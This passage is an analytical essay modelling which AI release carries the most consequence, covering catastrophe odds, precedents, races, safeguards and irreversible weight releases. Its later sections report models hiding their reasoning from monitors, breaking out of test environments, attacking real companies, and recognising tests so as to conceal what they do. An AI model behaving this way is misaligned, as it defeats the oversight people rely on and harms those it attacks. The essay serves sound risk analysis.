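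A catastrophe that ends the series needs separate treatment. If a release does so much damage that nobody ever releases another model, it is almost certainly the most consequential release, and it is last by definition, just as the highest in a series of records always comes last. We can't infer from this whether the catastrophe comes early or late. If each release has a 10% chance of causing one, there is a 41% chance that it happens within the first five releases, and the first release is more likely to cause it than any other.

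Reviewers of past releases will never find one that killed everyone, because they would not have survived it. A long run of harmless releases is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about smaller harms, which survivors can record.

The chance that a release causes a catastrophe probably rises with capability. Suppose it is 1% for the first release and is multiplied by 1.3 with each one after that. There is then a 36% chance of a catastrophe within ten releases, but only a 9% chance within the first five. If releases continue until a catastrophe ends the series, the thirteenth is the most likely to cause it. Later releases are more dangerous, but they are less likely to happen because a catastrophe may already have ended the series. This second effect outweighs the first once a single release has more than a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same threshold as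 before.

### Precedents and races

Early decisions could matter more than this model allows if they influence all the later ones. In the model, the typical stakes of the nine later releases total 41.6 times those of the first. For the first release to matter as much as the tenth, it would have to change the outcome of every later release by 23% of that release's stakes. This percentage doesn't depend on the number of releases, because adding releases raises the last one's stakes and the total stakes the first can influence in the same proportion. A precedent could be that strong, but its influence would have to last through the whole series.

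Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI followed GPT-2's staged release with similar ones in 2019, but the industry soon settled on testing models, adding safeguards and releasing them. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, Mythos Preview was the first major language model since GPT-2 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society.

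Restrictions like those on Mythos Preview spread faster. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the two companies as converging on selective access for the models most capable of cyberattacks. Later that month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

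Anthropic's example may not have caused all of this, since OpenAI found dangerous capabilities in its own model and the government was applying pressure. Still, companies seem more willing to follow a precedent when the danger can be demonstrated. If so, precedents are a weaker reason to expect the most consequential decision to come early.

The argument about races is stronger, because a race can continue without anyone agreeing to it. GPT-4 may have mattered mainly by persuading competitors to invest. If it brought every later model forward by even a few months, it left less time to prepare for all of them. OpenAI's forecasters expected a six-month delay in releasing GPT-4 to help, but they didn't consider what would have happened if it had never been built. Other companies could train large models too, so part of the race would have happened anyway.

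### Lessons and safeguards

Developers also learn from each release, which should make later ones safer. OpenAI used ChatGPT data to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on one internal factuality test. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a weaker Opus model before making Mythos-class models widely available. This kind of learning works best when the weaker model has the same problem but does less harm.

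In the model, safeguards slow the growth in stakes. If the potential harm rises by 30% with each release but safeguards prevent an additional 15% of what would otherwise remain, the typical stakes grow by 10.5% per release. The last of ten releases then has a 15% chance of being the most consequential, compared with 6% for the first. If safeguards prevent an additional 23% each time, the typical stakes stop growing and every release is equally likely to be the most consequential.

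The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal way around them, and Anthropic said the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. But Anthropic expected that someone would probably find one eventually. Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour seem weaker. In April, Anthropic admitted that late in its tests of Mythos Preview it had discovered mistakes that could have led it to overestimate how reliably it could monitor the model's reasoning. By November, Mills's sources were describing models that hid their reasoning entirely.

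Safeguards may be improving fastest against misuse by customers. A company that keeps its strongest model internal already avoids most of that risk, but it still faces the risk it understands least.

### Releases that cannot be undone

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order. It could do this because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, cannot recall them. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

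Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse, which favours waiting when the danger is uncertain. Suppose that publishing has a 5% chance of causing harm equal to 100 months of the model's benefits, and that another month of tests would reveal the danger half of the time. Waiting would forgo one month of benefits but prevent expected harm equal to 2.5 months of benefits. The decision to wait is easy to reverse, so it usually has lower stakes than the decision to publish.

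A model's weights become less important as better models replace them, so an early irreversible release doesn't necessarily matter more than a later one, even though it has longer to have effects. GPT-2's weights are still public, and hardly anyone would notice if they disappeared. An irreversible release has lasting importance mainly if the damage is permanent or makes further damage more likely. A stolen copy of a model that can improve itself would be an extreme example.

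Even a hosted release can have effects that nobody can undo. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw and steal a hospital's records, switching off the model won't get the records back. Anthropic's partners can prevent such attacks by repairing the flaws they know about, but only if they do so before an attacker uses them.

### One decisive deployment

Some people expect a single deployment to matter far more than all the others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) suggests that this would arguably require a large discontinuity in capability. AI Impacts reviewed arguments for such a discontinuity around the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) and found them unconvincing, though not decisively so.

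One of those arguments is that a company with a single AGI could immediately run huge numbers of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of almost all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers overnight, but it replaces a player that is only slightly worse. Similarly, if many copies of a slightly weaker AI are already at work, the next one won't transform the world by itself.

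This reply is persuasive for general capability, but stakes can be more uneven than capability. In the ten-release model, typical stakes rise smoothly, but the noise is large enough to create a 12% chance that the most consequential release has at least ten times the stakes of the runner-up. A modest improvement in general ability might, for instance, be enough to let a model reliably exploit flaws. The reply also depends on the slightly weaker system already being in wide use. If companies keep several generations internal, the next public release could replace a much weaker model.

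Yudkowsky argues that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try", because once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Researchers can correct mistakes in weaker systems, but that doesn't guarantee their methods will work on the first system above this threshold. The argument holds even without a large jump, since a small step could cross the threshold, just as a small change made the first nuclear reactor self-sustaining.

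On this view, the most consequential deployment comes some time after the first. Failure would end the series, but many more powerful systems may follow if it succeeds. A company could also cross the threshold before any public release, when it first lets a new model work on its internal systems, so Anthropic's 24-hour review in February may be closer to the critical decision than its announcement in April.

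Christiano agreed in 2022 that the first critical try has to succeed, but argued that we can learn how to succeed beforehand. Researchers can study failures in weaker systems and test their methods on examples they create deliberately. Christiano saw a harder problem in the fact that nothing forces companies to find a solution before they go ahead.

The incidents of 2026 support part of this reply. Models broke out of test environments and attacked real companies without causing a global catastrophe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. But experiments on weaker models are less informative if stronger ones recognise the tests and hide what they are doing. Mills quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to trick them successfully,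 at which point many existing safety methods would stop working.
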